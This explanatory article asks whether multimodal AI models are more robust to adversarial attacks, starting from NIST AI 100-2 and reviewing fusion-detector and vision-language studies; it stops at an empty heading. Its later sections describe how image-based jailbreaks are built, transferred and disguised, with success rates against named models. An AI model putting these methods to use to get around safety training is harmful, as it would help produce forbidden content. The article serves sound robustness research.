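# Are multimodal AI models more robust to adversarial attacks? The question raised in NIST AI 100-2

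## What does NIST ask, and what would "more robust" mean?

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, text, audio, or distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR). Some multimodal models, called fusion models, combine several modalities into one prediction. A driverless car, for instance, may use a camera and a LiDAR unit together to detect whether a pedestrian is ahead. Others, called vision-language models, are language models that also accept images and answer in text. Both are open to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make the model fail. In AI 100-2, its report on adversarial machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers whether having several inputs lets a model survive an attack on any one of them, and doubts that it does.

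NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a taxonomy that classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes known mitigations. Its guidance is voluntary, but it has some influence as a shared vocabulary. In a spring 2025 talk, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) called it a foundational standard and said that its new index of attacks would help industry build compliance-checking products. The question about multimodal models is not in that index. It appears near the end of the report, in a chapter on open challenges, so it is closer to a considered opinion than to part of the standard vocabulary.

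### Perturbations, budgets and redundancy

An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an input. In the classic image case, the change is too small for a person to notice but makes the model misclassify the picture. An attacker with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its internal parameters, can compute such a change by repeatedly shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error, then trimming the total change to the permitted size. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge but can send the model inputs and study the outputs, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning it also works on the target.

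The permitted size is the perturbation budget, which researchers usually write as ε. For images, a common rule limits every pixel separately. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels lie 1/255 apart, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of eight levels up or down. Take a model *f* with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a correct answer *y*. A single-modality attack looks for a perturbation δ₁ such that

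*f*(*x*₁ + δ₁, *x*₂) ≠ *y*, where no entry of δ₁ exceeds ε₁ in size,

and it leaves *x*₂ clean. A simultaneous attack looks for δ₁ and δ₂ together, with a budget for each. Because the simultaneous attacker can always set δ₂ to zero, the best simultaneous attack is never weaker than the best attack on *x*₁ alone.

The two budgets have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to compare a change of eight brightness levels with moving a LiDAR point a few centimetres or replacing three words. The search for an attack also differs between images and text. Vassilev and colleagues point out that image data are continuous, so the gradient methods just described apply directly, while text is discrete and an altered sentence has to preserve the meaning of the original.

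Redundancy means that more than one modality carries the same task-relevant information. A pedestrian appears in both the camera image and the LiDAR data, so if an attack hides the pedestrian from the camera, the LiDAR data still contain the evidence. Engineers reasonably rely on this backup against accidents such as fog or a dead sensor, but robustness to an adversary is different. Vassilev and colleagues describe accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. A random fault rarely produces the most damaging change, whereas an attacker searches for it. Ordinary training also gives a model little practice at overriding one input when another contradicts it, because the inputs mostly agree in clean data.

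Nor does every multimodal model have redundancy in the first place. Someone who uploads a photo to a chat assistant and asks what breed the dog is has supplied two inputs that complete each other. The question contains nothing about the breed, so it cannot back up the photo if somebody has tampered with it. The argument from redundancy has far more purchase on a camera paired with LiDAR. (Oddly, NIST's own list of modalities files LiDAR under images, which would make such a detector unimodal. The argument only works if one counts them separately.)

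### How the passage changed

The passage dates back at least to March 2023, when NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) for public comment until the end of September. The draft already had a section headed "Multimodal Models: Are They More Robust?". The finished edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), released in January 2024, kept the heading and wording and changed only the section and reference numbers. NIST made substantive edits to the passage in March 2025.

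| | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Multimodal Models: Are They More Robust?" (Section 4.6) | "Multimodal Models" (Section 4.2.3) |
| Redundancy argument | "natural to assume", but not necessarily true | not necessarily true |
| Adversarial training | "prohibitively expensive" in practical multimodal applications | "may become prohibitively expensive" as modality combinations multiply |
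| Highlighted box | Mitigations aimed at one modality are unlikely to be robust; real attackers use whatever attack is available | The point about mitigations only |
| Introduction | Mentions multimodal learning as a possible defence, and simultaneous attacks against it | No such passage |

Most of these changes are tidying, but the one on adversarial training is more substantive. Adversarial training means generating attacked inputs while the model trains and teaching it the correct answer for them. It is among the few defences against perturbations that have held up reasonably well. The 2024 edition rules it out for practical multimodal work because it takes too many resources. The 2025 edition says the resources needed depend on the number of combinations of modalities, which is easier to defend. An attacker facing *k* modalities can alter any non-empty subset of them, which gives 2^*k*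 − 1 combinations, or three for two modalities, seven for three and fifteen for four. Covering three combinations is a burden, but it is hard to see why it must be prohibitive. Neither edition cites any work for the claim.

NIST still treats the question as open, even though the question mark is gone. The 2025 text still says that multimodal models "might not be more robust", and an earlier section still lists testing their resilience to perturbations, attacks on training data and attacks on privacy as an open challenge. The wording may well change again, since Vassilev described the report as maintained annually and listed another edition after the 2025 one, with its year left blank.

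### The claims and the works behind them

Besides the remark about cost, the 2025 passage makes four claims:

1. Combining modalities and training on clean data alone does not seem to improve adversarial robustness. Here Vassilev and colleagues cite nothing.
2. Unless developers make an additional effort to exploit the redundancy, an attack on a single modality can compromise a multimodal model, across a wide range of tasks, even though the other inputs are intact. The support is Karren Yang and colleagues' *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, which appeared at a 2021 computer-vision conference, and a 2020 paper on data fusion by Youngjoon Yu and colleagues (references 417 and 424).
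3. Researchers have efficient ways to construct simultaneous attacks, which suggests that multimodal models might not be more robust. For this the passage cites three works on systems that caption images or answer questions about them: Hongge Chen and colleagues (2017), Vasu Sharma and colleagues (2018) and Xiaojun Xu and colleagues (2017), which are references 77, 333 and 415.
4. Mitigations that consider only single-modality perturbations are therefore not likely to be robust. This is an inference from the third claim.

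The inference in the fourth claim is sound as far as it goes. If a defence compares inputs and discounts the one that disagrees with the others, an attacker who alters all of them consistently leaves it no clean input to check against. How much this matters depends on whether attackers can reach every input, which varies a great deal between, say, a car's sensors and a web page that a chat assistant is reading.

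Vassilev and colleagues cite the work by Yang and colleagues for the second claim, and in the section on data modalities they also cite it for the statement that multimodal models "may provide some resilience against attacks". The condition about additional effort makes the two uses compatible. Redundancy can help, but a developer does not get the benefit simply by adding a second input. NIST therefore denies that robustness follows from redundancy, but leaves open that some multimodal models are more robust than their unimodal counterparts.

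All five works cited in the multimodal passage date from 2017 to 2021, before chat models that accept images were in wide use. Elsewhere in the same edition, Vassilev and colleagues cite many papers from 2023 and 2024, for example on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. The multimodal passage was not updated to the same extent. Its evidence concerns fusion models and an earlier generation of captioning and question-answering systems, and it may hold for those. Applying it to current vision-language models is a fairly long extrapolation, because attackers of these models often want a forbidden answer rather than a wrong label, and the inputs often are not redundant.

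### Three comparisons

"More robust" needs a "than", and NIST's heading did not have one. There are at least three candidates.

The natural reading of NIST's question is a comparison between a multimodal model and a unimodal baseline. For example, one could test a camera-and-LiDAR detector and a comparable camera-only detector against the same attack with the same budget. A developer would want to know the result before adding a second sensor for safety.

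One can compare the channels of a single model, for example by attacking a detector's camera input and then its LiDAR input to see which attack makes it fail sooner. This helps in deciding which input to guard, but it doesn't show whether the model would be more robust without one of them.

One can measure how far a model's accuracy under attack falls below its accuracy on clean inputs. This comparison is the easiest to run because it needs no second model.

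A toy calculation shows how the answers differ. Suppose a detector adds up evidence from its inputs and reports a pedestrian whenever the total is above zero. The camera contributes 3 and the LiDAR contributes 2. An attack on the camera can lower its contribution by 4 within the attack budget. The camera-only detector then ends at 3 − 4 = −1 and misses the pedestrian, while the fusion detector ends at 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 and still reports one. On this test fusion is more robust, as expected from the redundancy argument.

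Now suppose the attacker targets the LiDAR instead, with a budget that allows a reduction of 6. The fusion detector ends at 3 + 2 − 6 = −1 and misses the pedestrian. The camera-only detector has no LiDAR input, so this attack cannot affect it. The second sensor adds evidence, but it also gives the attacker another input to target. If the attacker can choose either sensor, both detectors fail, the camera-only detector through the camera and the fusion detector through the LiDAR. Real models do not add up evidence this neatly, but even for them "the same attack" has no clear meaning when the baseline lacks the input under attack. A researcher has to decide how to handle that case before reporting that either model is more robust.

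The calculation also shows how easily a ranking of channels can change. The LiDAR was the weak point only because its budget allowed a reduction of 6. If the budget had allowed a reduction of only 4, the fusion detector would have withstood that attack too. Pixel levels and centimetres can't be converted into each other, so someone has to set the two budgets by judgement, perhaps by asking what a real attacker could do unnoticed, and the ranking depends on that choice.

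Comparisons with clean performance can mislead in a different way. Suppose a fusion detector is right 90% of the time on clean inputs and 60% under attack, while its camera-only counterpart drops from 70% to 50%. The fusion detector loses 30 points rather than 20, but it is still 10 points more accurate under attack. Fusion would look fragile in a paper that reported only the 30-point loss and robust in one that reported only the two scores under attack, even though both papers would be accurate.

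A large drop from clean performance is enough to show that a single-modality attack can compromise a multimodal model, and building one simultaneous attack is enough to show that such attacks exist. Neither finding shows whether the model is more robust than a unimodal baseline, since unimodal models without defences also fall to white-box attacks. Of NIST's four claims, only the one about clean training makes that comparison directly, and NIST cites no evidence for it. Vassilev and colleagues complain elsewhere in the report that results in this field are routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods. Papers on multimodal models can also differ in their choice of baseline.

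## Can an attack on one input defeat a model that has several?

Suppose a model has three inputs, and each gives the right answer a score of +2. The model averages the scores and answers correctly if the average is above zero. If an attacker lowers one score by 3, the average drops to +1 and the answer is still right. If the attacker lowers it by 10, the average drops to about −1.33 and the answer is wrong, even though the other two inputs still give the right answer +2. A model that took the median would get +2 either way, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the lowest score is.

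So an averaging model is safe only if something limits how far one score can move. The perturbation budget limits only the change to the input, and in a neural network a small change to the input can cause a large change in the internal features. For example, a colour image of 1,280 by 380 pixels holds about 1.46 million values, and a feature might be a weighted sum of them, with every weight either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who shifts each value by 16/256, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the feature by about 91. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by less than 0.1. Real networks stack many such sums with other operations in between, but many tiny changes still add up when they all push the same way.

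We can put the two parts together. Suppose the model takes a weighted sum of the scores, with weight *w*ₘ on input *m*, and call the clean score ξₘ that input's margin. Let τᵢ be the most that the score of input *i* can move per unit of change in that input. Then no attack on input *i* alone can succeed as long as

ε < (*w*₁ξ₁ + … + *w*ₖξₖ) / (*w*ᵢτᵢ).

With three equal weights and margins of 2, this comes to 6/τ. A model with one of those inputs has a guarantee of 2/τ, so fusion triples the guaranteed budget, provided the inputs agree. But τ can be very large, and if 6/τ is far below the attacker's budget, neither model is guaranteed to withstand the attack. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) gives a bound for two inputs that uses the same quantities, with the corollary that larger margins make the fused model more robust.

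### Three inputs, one of them attacked

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define a single-source perturbation of input *i* as

δ⁽ⁱ⁾ = arg max L(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ, *x*₋ᵢ), *y*), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and *x*₋ᵢ stands for the other inputs, which stay clean. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the output as wrong as possible. Because *f* also takes the clean inputs, the attacker can tailor the change to outweigh them.

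The study by Yang and colleagues is the main work behind NIST's claim that an attack on a single modality can compromise a multimodal model. They tested the claim on three tasks with three inputs each: recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects in KITTI (a driving dataset), and judging whether a film reviewer on video sounds positive or negative. They trained the models on clean data and joined the features from the three inputs shortly before the final layers. For comparison, they trained two-input models that never receive the attacked input.

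| Task and measure | All inputs clean | One input attacked | Attacked input left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, accuracy | 30.2% | Video 0.0%, motion 0.0%, sound 0.0% | 21.9%, 23.8%, 25.6% |
| Cars, average precision (out of 100) | 93.5 | Camera 14.3, LiDAR 1.6, stereo depth 3.6 | 90.4, 93.2, 92.8 |
| Positive or negative review, accuracy | 79.8% | Sound 56.9%, video 51.2%, text 39.5% | 78.6%, 73.4%, 69.8% |

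The attack budgets were 8/256 for the video and motion frames, 16/256 for each of the detector's three inputs, 0.8 for the audio features (on their own scale), and one replaced word per sentence for text. The car detector is the most telling case because any two of its inputs are enough to score above 90, yet the three-input model still collapses when one is attacked. Discarding the attacked input would have worked far better. Oddly, the film-review result of 39.5% is worse than guessing.

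Averaging the outputs of three single-input models did no better. Accuracy on kitchen actions fell from 27.6% to 0.0% whichever input Yang and colleagues attacked. When they attacked the video, though, the averaging model still had the correct verb among its top five guesses 58.1% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the model that joins features.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its inputs. Yang and colleagues also built attacks on a single-input classifier, then fed the altered input to the fusion model alongside two clean ones. Action accuracy fell from 30.2% to at most 0.4%. These attacks were only partly black-box, because the single-input classifier used the same pretrained feature extractors as the fusion model.

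Yang and colleagues report that on the action and detection tasks, the multimodal models were not significantly better than a unimodal model under the same attack, and often scored close to zero. They had expected two clean inputs to help at least somewhat. They give no attacked scores for the unimodal models. I'd read the result narrowly, because when one model scores near zero, another can hardly score worse. It shows that fusion can fail to help at these attack budgets, but it is little evidence about smaller ones.

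The other paper NIST cites offers less evidence. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks on one network, which takes a colour image and a thermal image of a street and labels every pixel. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, an iterative attack on the colour image left the network with 52.8% of its score on unaltered images, an attack on the thermal image left 55.2%, and an attack on both left 35.0%. At 40/255, the figures were 28.6%, 33.2% and 27.3%.

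Those last figures are worse than they look, because the score is an average over nine classes, one of which is unlabelled background. A network that got only the background right could score up to 0.111, and the colour attack alone pushed the network to 0.108. Yu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that attacking one sensor can ruin this model. They also write that fusion was as vulnerable as a single-modality model, but they report no results for one. At the smallest budget, their one-step attack on the colour image did more damage than the iterative attack, which should be stronger, so the search probably did not find the worst case.

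### Camera and LiDAR: a more favourable result

In *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) compared fusion with single sensors directly. For a heavily revised 2022 version, which bears more closely on NIST's question than the original, they trained variants of the YOLO object detector from scratch. Two variants combined camera and LiDAR, one by early fusion (adding LiDAR depth to the image as an extra channel) and one by late fusion (processing each sensor separately and joining the features near the end). On clean data, the two fusion detectors scored 0.361 and 0.350, the camera-only detector 0.322 and the LiDAR-only detector 0.238.

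Under attack, the fusion detectors were usually more robust than the single-sensor detector that received the same attack. Wang and colleagues plot the attacked scores as curves over a range of attack budgets, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The fusion detectors could still be easy to fool. According to a table in the original version, a sticker covering half of the car's outline box, with no limit on its colours, made the late-fusion detector miss the car about 75% of the time and the early-fusion detector 92% of the time. Average precision fell from 0.603 to 0.068 for late fusion and from 0.607 to 0.005 for early fusion.

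Attacks on the LiDAR input had almost no effect. Even when Wang and colleagues allowed points to move by up to five metres, neither fusion detector missed any cars. A LiDAR-only classifier in the same experiments was extremely vulnerable to shifts of one metre, so fusion helped a great deal compared with LiDAR alone. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found recent LiDAR-only detectors as vulnerable as their predecessors.

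The reason it helped is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues also switched each sensor off. Without LiDAR, the early-fusion detector's average precision went from 0.607 to 0.606, and without the camera it fell to zero. The detector in effect ignored LiDAR, so an attack on that sensor could not fool it. The late-fusion detector did use LiDAR, since its average precision fell to 0.345 without it, but it scored only 0.055 without the camera. Neither detector could have relied on LiDAR alone when the camera was under attack.

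These attacks also appear to have been weaker than they could have been. In several of the original experiments, attacking both sensors did slightly less damage than attacking the camera alone. Attacking both should do at least as much damage, so the search must have missed stronger attacks, as Wang and colleagues themselves suspect.

### Why do the results disagree?

The task can't be the main reason, because both groups tested two-dimensional object detection on KITTI with YOLO-style detectors. In the revision, the KITTI results mostly matched those on Waymo, a second driving dataset.

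The difference in the number of inputs would predict the opposite of what the two studies found. Yang and colleagues used three inputs and Wang and colleagues used two, and by the averaging argument a third input should make the model harder to defeat. Extra clean inputs did help offset the attack in a side experiment by Yang and colleagues, which treated several frames of a video as separate inputs. With one frame attacked, a late-fusion model was 46.9% accurate with two frames and 67.0% with five, compared with 73.5% for five clean frames.

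Findings conflict on whether early or late fusion is more robust. In the same five-frame test, an early-fusion model fell from 70.9% to 22.5%, far below late fusion. Yang and colleagues suggest that early mixing lets the attacked input contaminate the features of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues originally found late fusion more robust too, but the revised version of their work reports the opposite for models without adversarial training. I don't see a general rule in these results. An early-fusion model that makes little use of LiDAR, for example, will do well against LiDAR attacks for reasons unrelated to where the mixing happens.

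Training is a more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues first trained a separate detector for each KITTI input and then trained a fusion layer on top, so the fused model kept any weaknesses the separate detectors had. Their transfer attacks on the kitchen task show that such weaknesses carry over. Training everything together from scratch might produce less fragile features, but this is a guess. Testing it would require two detectors that differ only in how they were trained.

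My best guess is that the budget explains more of the gap than anything else. Yang and colleagues used one budget per input, large enough to bring most scores close to their minimum, while Wang and colleagues varied theirs. In the original version of Wang and colleagues' paper, precision also fell close to zero once the budget or the sticker was large enough. If the budget does explain the gap, both findings are correct, because fusion raises the budget an attacker needs, but a large enough budget still defeats the model.

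### The audio-visual theorem

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) present a theorem that, for at least one sample, an attack on one input can break a model that combines several inputs, even if the attack is no larger than that input's robustness threshold. The threshold is the smallest attack that changes the answer of a model using that input alone.

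The proof uses a sample on which sound and video disagree. Suppose the correct answer is negative, and the sound scores −3 but the video wrongly scores +1. The fused total is −2, so the model answers correctly. An attacker who pushes the sound score up to −0.5 makes the total +0.5, and the model answers wrongly. A sound-only model would still answer correctly at −0.5, so fusion made this sample easier to attack.

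But the result depends on the video already being wrong. If the video had scored −1, the attacker would have had to push the sound score above +1 to change the fused answer, and the sound-only model would have failed first. The theorem shows that at least one sample can be broken this way, not that fusion is worse on average, and it relies on samples where redundancy has already failed.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, fusion models did better on average when only one input was attacked. They used AudioSet, a dataset of about two million video clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound, and the same attack budget for every model. Scores are mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

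| Model | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.383 | 0.183 | – | – |
| Sound and video | 0.427 | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.182 |

The fused model scores higher both before and after the sound attack, and its score drops less. This is the comparison needed to answer NIST's question, and it clearly favors fusion. The advantage disappears once the attacker can alter both inputs. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that multimodal systems are not always more robust, but their table is also some of the better evidence that they sometimes are.

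The effect of an attack depends heavily on how much the task relies on the attacked input. On their second dataset, Kinetics-Sounds, where the video carries most of the information, attacking the sound reduced accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.6%, while attacking the video reduced it to 6.6%. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports large differences between modalities when they are attacked one at a time, and stronger attacks when the attacker concentrates on the more susceptible ones. An attacker who can choose will target the weakest input, so averaging results over inputs overstates the model's robustness.

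### Cameras and radar in 2026

Newer systems show the same imbalance. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five published algorithms that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects in three dimensions and three for estimating depth. They applied eight kinds of camera perturbation and three kinds of radar perturbation, always to one sensor at a time.

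Camera perturbations did much more damage. Under the strongest vertical motion blur, the detection score of an algorithm called CRN fell from 0.473 to 0.354, a loss of 25%. The average error of a depth estimator called Cam&mmWave rose from 2.04 to 10.42, and even the mildest setting took it to 7.16. On the radar side, introducing depth errors of 200% cost CRN about 8% of its score and raised Cam&mmWave's error by 13%. Deleting 70% of the radar points cost CRN less than 3%. (CRN's clean score differs between the camera and radar experiments, so only the relative changes are comparable.)

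The detection losses may understate the damage to the camera. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front-camera images, and the cars in their dataset, nuScenes, carry six cameras. The other detector, RADIANT, levelled off at about 0.27 under nearly every kind of strong camera perturbation. This would be expected if the front view had become useless and the other five still worked, assuming the score covers all six.

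Zhou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the algorithms' design. The algorithms rely on the dense camera image, treat the sparse radar points as supplementary, and filter out or give less weight to radar points that don't fit. This protects against false radar readings, much as the camera-and-LiDAR detectors were protected from false LiDAR points, but it also means the radar can do little to correct the model's output when the camera is wrong.

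These perturbations are blurs, lens distortions and fixed kinds of radar corruption. Zhou and colleagues chose their type and strength in advance and did not search for the change that would hurt each model most. In NIST's terms, the tests measure something closer to average-case than worst-case performance. An optimised attack could do more harm, perhaps through the radar too. The study also has no camera-only or radar-only baseline, so it can show which sensor these models depend on, but not whether adding radar made them more or less robust than a camera-only model.

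## Does accepting images make a language model easier to attack?

The two inputs of a vision-language model usually carry different information, as with the photo of a dog and the question about its breed, so the redundancy argument rarely applies.

Attackers also have more control over a chat assistant's inputs than over a car's. Someone trying to get an assistant to explain how to commit a crime types the question and uploads the image, whereas someone trying to fool a car has to reach its sensors and may reach only one. The jailbreak succeeds if either the text or the image works. The attacker also doesn't need to hide the altered image from anyone, so a perturbation budget, which limits how much the image can be changed, matters little.

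The other goal researchers study is misdescription, such as getting a model to report an ambulance when the photo shows a tank. The victim may be an honest user who received a doctored picture. The attacker has to make the change inconspicuous and often doesn't control the text that accompanies the picture. That text might therefore help against misdescription in a way that it can't against a jailbreak.

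### Compared with a text-only model

In a typical open vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into features, a connector converts these into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model processes everything together. Suppose a developer adds the encoder and connector but leaves the language model itself unchanged, or "frozen". Write *f*(*t*) for the original model's answer to a text *t*, and *g*(*t*, *x*) for the new model's answer when an image *x* comes with it. Without an image the two models are identical:

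*g*(*t*, no image) = *f*(*t*).

Every text that jailbreaks *f* therefore jailbreaks *g*, and *g* may have further weaknesses that involve images. The worst-case robustness of *g* therefore cannot exceed that of *f*.

This argument no longer holds if the developer also retrains the language model, because retraining could make it handle text better or worse. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) compares LLaVA v1.5-7B with Vicuna-7B, the text-only model inside it, and finds that the visual training weakened refusals even when the request contained no image. This is the right comparison for NIST's question, but it covers only one pair of small models with fairly weak safeguards. A developer could also repair the damage with more safety training.

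### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

The early evidence dates from 2023. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues optimised a single image to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They paired the image with 40 harmful requests, most of them unrelated to those sentences, and checked the answers by hand. Their main target was MiniGPT-4, which contains a frozen copy of Vicuna. The figures are the percentage of answers that contained the harmful content.

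| Type of request | Ordinary image | Attacked image, 16/255 | Attacked image, no limit | Text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Harm to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The text attack replaced the image with an equally long string of optimised words. Since Vicuna was frozen, this amounts to attacking the text-only model. The text attack did less damage than the unlimited image attack in every category, despite using about 12 times as much computation.

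Attacks are easier to find in images than in text because an attacker can use gradients to adjust pixels in small steps. Words can't be changed gradually, so a text attacker has to swap whole words, and the model's gradients are only a rough guide to which swaps will help. Images also give the attacker more possible inputs to choose from. Qi and colleagues calculate that a picture taking up 32 word positions in MiniGPT-4 has about 10^362,507 possible settings, compared with 10^128 for 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary.

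*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found an even larger gap. Its image attacks made all four open models tested produce chosen toxic phrases 100% of the time, while the best text attack succeeded on Vicuna 8% of the time. But the paper also showed that the text attacks were poor. It tested them on an older model, GPT-2, in cases where a brute-force search had shown that a successful text existed. The better of two attacks found one in only 11.1% of cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens (words or word fragments). The 8% figure is therefore little evidence of how robust Vicuna was. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed too, and Qi and colleagues warned that the gap might narrow.

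The gap between image and text attacks later narrowed. A text attack called GCG soon used open models to build strings that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. The 2023 results still show that images were the easier route at the time, but part of the gap came from the limits of the text attacks then available.

### Do image jailbreaks transfer?

Outsiders can't compute gradients through a commercial model, so they have to build an attack on an open model and rely on it transferring. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with more than 40 open models, mostly from a research collection called Prismatic. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against, but almost none worked on any other model, even one that shared the same image encoder or language model. Images optimised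 against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When models started from identical parameters and differed only in some extra training data, the attack raised a score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original target. Schaeffer and colleagues got almost complete transfer when they built the attack using eight models closely related to the target, but an attacker rarely has that many close relatives of a commercial model. They stress that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible.

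*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that text jailbreaks did transfer between Prismatic models. It proposes that this is because all the models share text as their basic data, whereas an image disturbs the language model's internal activations, which each model arranges differently. If this is right, the resistance to transfer is specific to image inputs. An attacker who fails with an image can use text instead, so poor transfer of image jailbreaks doesn't make a vision-language model safer than a text-only one.

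In February 2026 an attack called UltraBreak did much better. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2-VL-7B to build one image, then tested it on five other open models and three small commercial ones. They also reran an older attack, UMK. The table gives average success rates, as judged by a language model, on the models that were not used to build either attack.

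| Requests and targets | No attack | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6% | 20.0% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1% | 21.8% | 58.5% |
| Mixed set, three commercial models | 20.0% | 14.6% | 32.3% |

The attack had a 71% success rate, but the no-attack column shows that the same models complied with 41% of the requests without it. The attack also changes the wording of the request, so some of the gain might have come from the text. On SafeBench, the new wording did not explain the gain, since four of the open models averaged 40.8% with the new wording alone and 71.8% with the image added. On AdvBench, LLaVA-1.6 already complied with 91.2% of requests without the image, but Qwen2.5-VL went from 0.4% to 35.8% when the image was present.

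The evidence from commercial models is weaker. Judging from the reported percentages, the set probably had only about 50 requests, so the gain is five to seven extra successes per model. The test without the image was run only on open models. The commercial models tested were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, none of which was its developer's strongest.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. UMK succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests against the model it was built on but failed on other models, the same pattern Schaeffer and colleagues had reported. They suspected that an unconstrained image has so many adjustable values that the search finds an image that exploits quirks of one model, and they suggested adding constraints. UltraBreak restricts the search to smooth patterns that still work after the image is shifted or rotated, and rewards answers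 for their meaning instead of their exact words.

The studies also used different measures. Schaeffer and colleagues scored how harmful and helpful each answer was, while the table above counts successful attacks. Cui, Li and colleagues also graded the quality of the AdvBench answers from 0 to 1, which is closer to Schaeffer and colleagues' measure. On that scale, the attack raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 0.02 to 0.27 and GLM-4.1V's from 0.02 to 0.19, so transfer looks more modest than it does in the table. Image jailbreaks can clearly transfer between open models, but it remains unsettled whether they transfer well to the best-defended commercial models.

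### The same request as text and as an image

An attacker can also avoid using gradients by disguising a harmful request in a picture that the model has to interpret. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four such disguises on six recent models and compared each with a text version. The cipher replaces words with symbols and supplies a key. Object replacement swaps out the harmful element of a scene, and text replacement does the same in a caption, so the model has to infer the missing element from context. The riddle conveys the harmful idea through analogies. Each cell in the table gives the success rate for text, then for the image. A request counts as successful if any of up to five tries worked.

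| Model | Cipher | Object replacement | Text replacement | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | – / 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
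| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |

The paper's abstract highlights the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 40.9% for the image against 10.7% for text. That is the largest advantage for images in the table, and on a single try the figures are 15.1% and 4.4%. The image version did better in 11 of the 23 pairs. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images, and the cipher result on Claude supports this. But the table doesn't show that models are generally easier to attack with images than with text, and the choice of model and disguise both matter more than whether the attack uses an image or text.

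The riddles worked better as text than as pictures on every model with results for both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the picture riddles being harder to understand, and the models did misread them more often. A model that fails to solve a riddle looks safe only because it didn't understand it, so the picture attack may get stronger as models get better at interpreting pictures.

All of these figures compare two channels of one model, not a model that accepts images with one that doesn't. The same is true of *Text2VLM* (2025), in which LLaVA and VILA models refused harmful requests less often in multimodal form than as plain text, and of *Beyond Text* (2025), in which visual disguises worked better than plain requests on GPT-4o, GLM-4.5v and two Llama 4 models. A plain request is also an easy baseline to beat because it has no disguise. Azulay and colleagues' matched text versions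 are a fairer test, and their results are correspondingly more mixed. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) discusses the possibility that an unrelated harmful scene in the image makes a model less willing to comply.

### Misdescription, and whether the question helps

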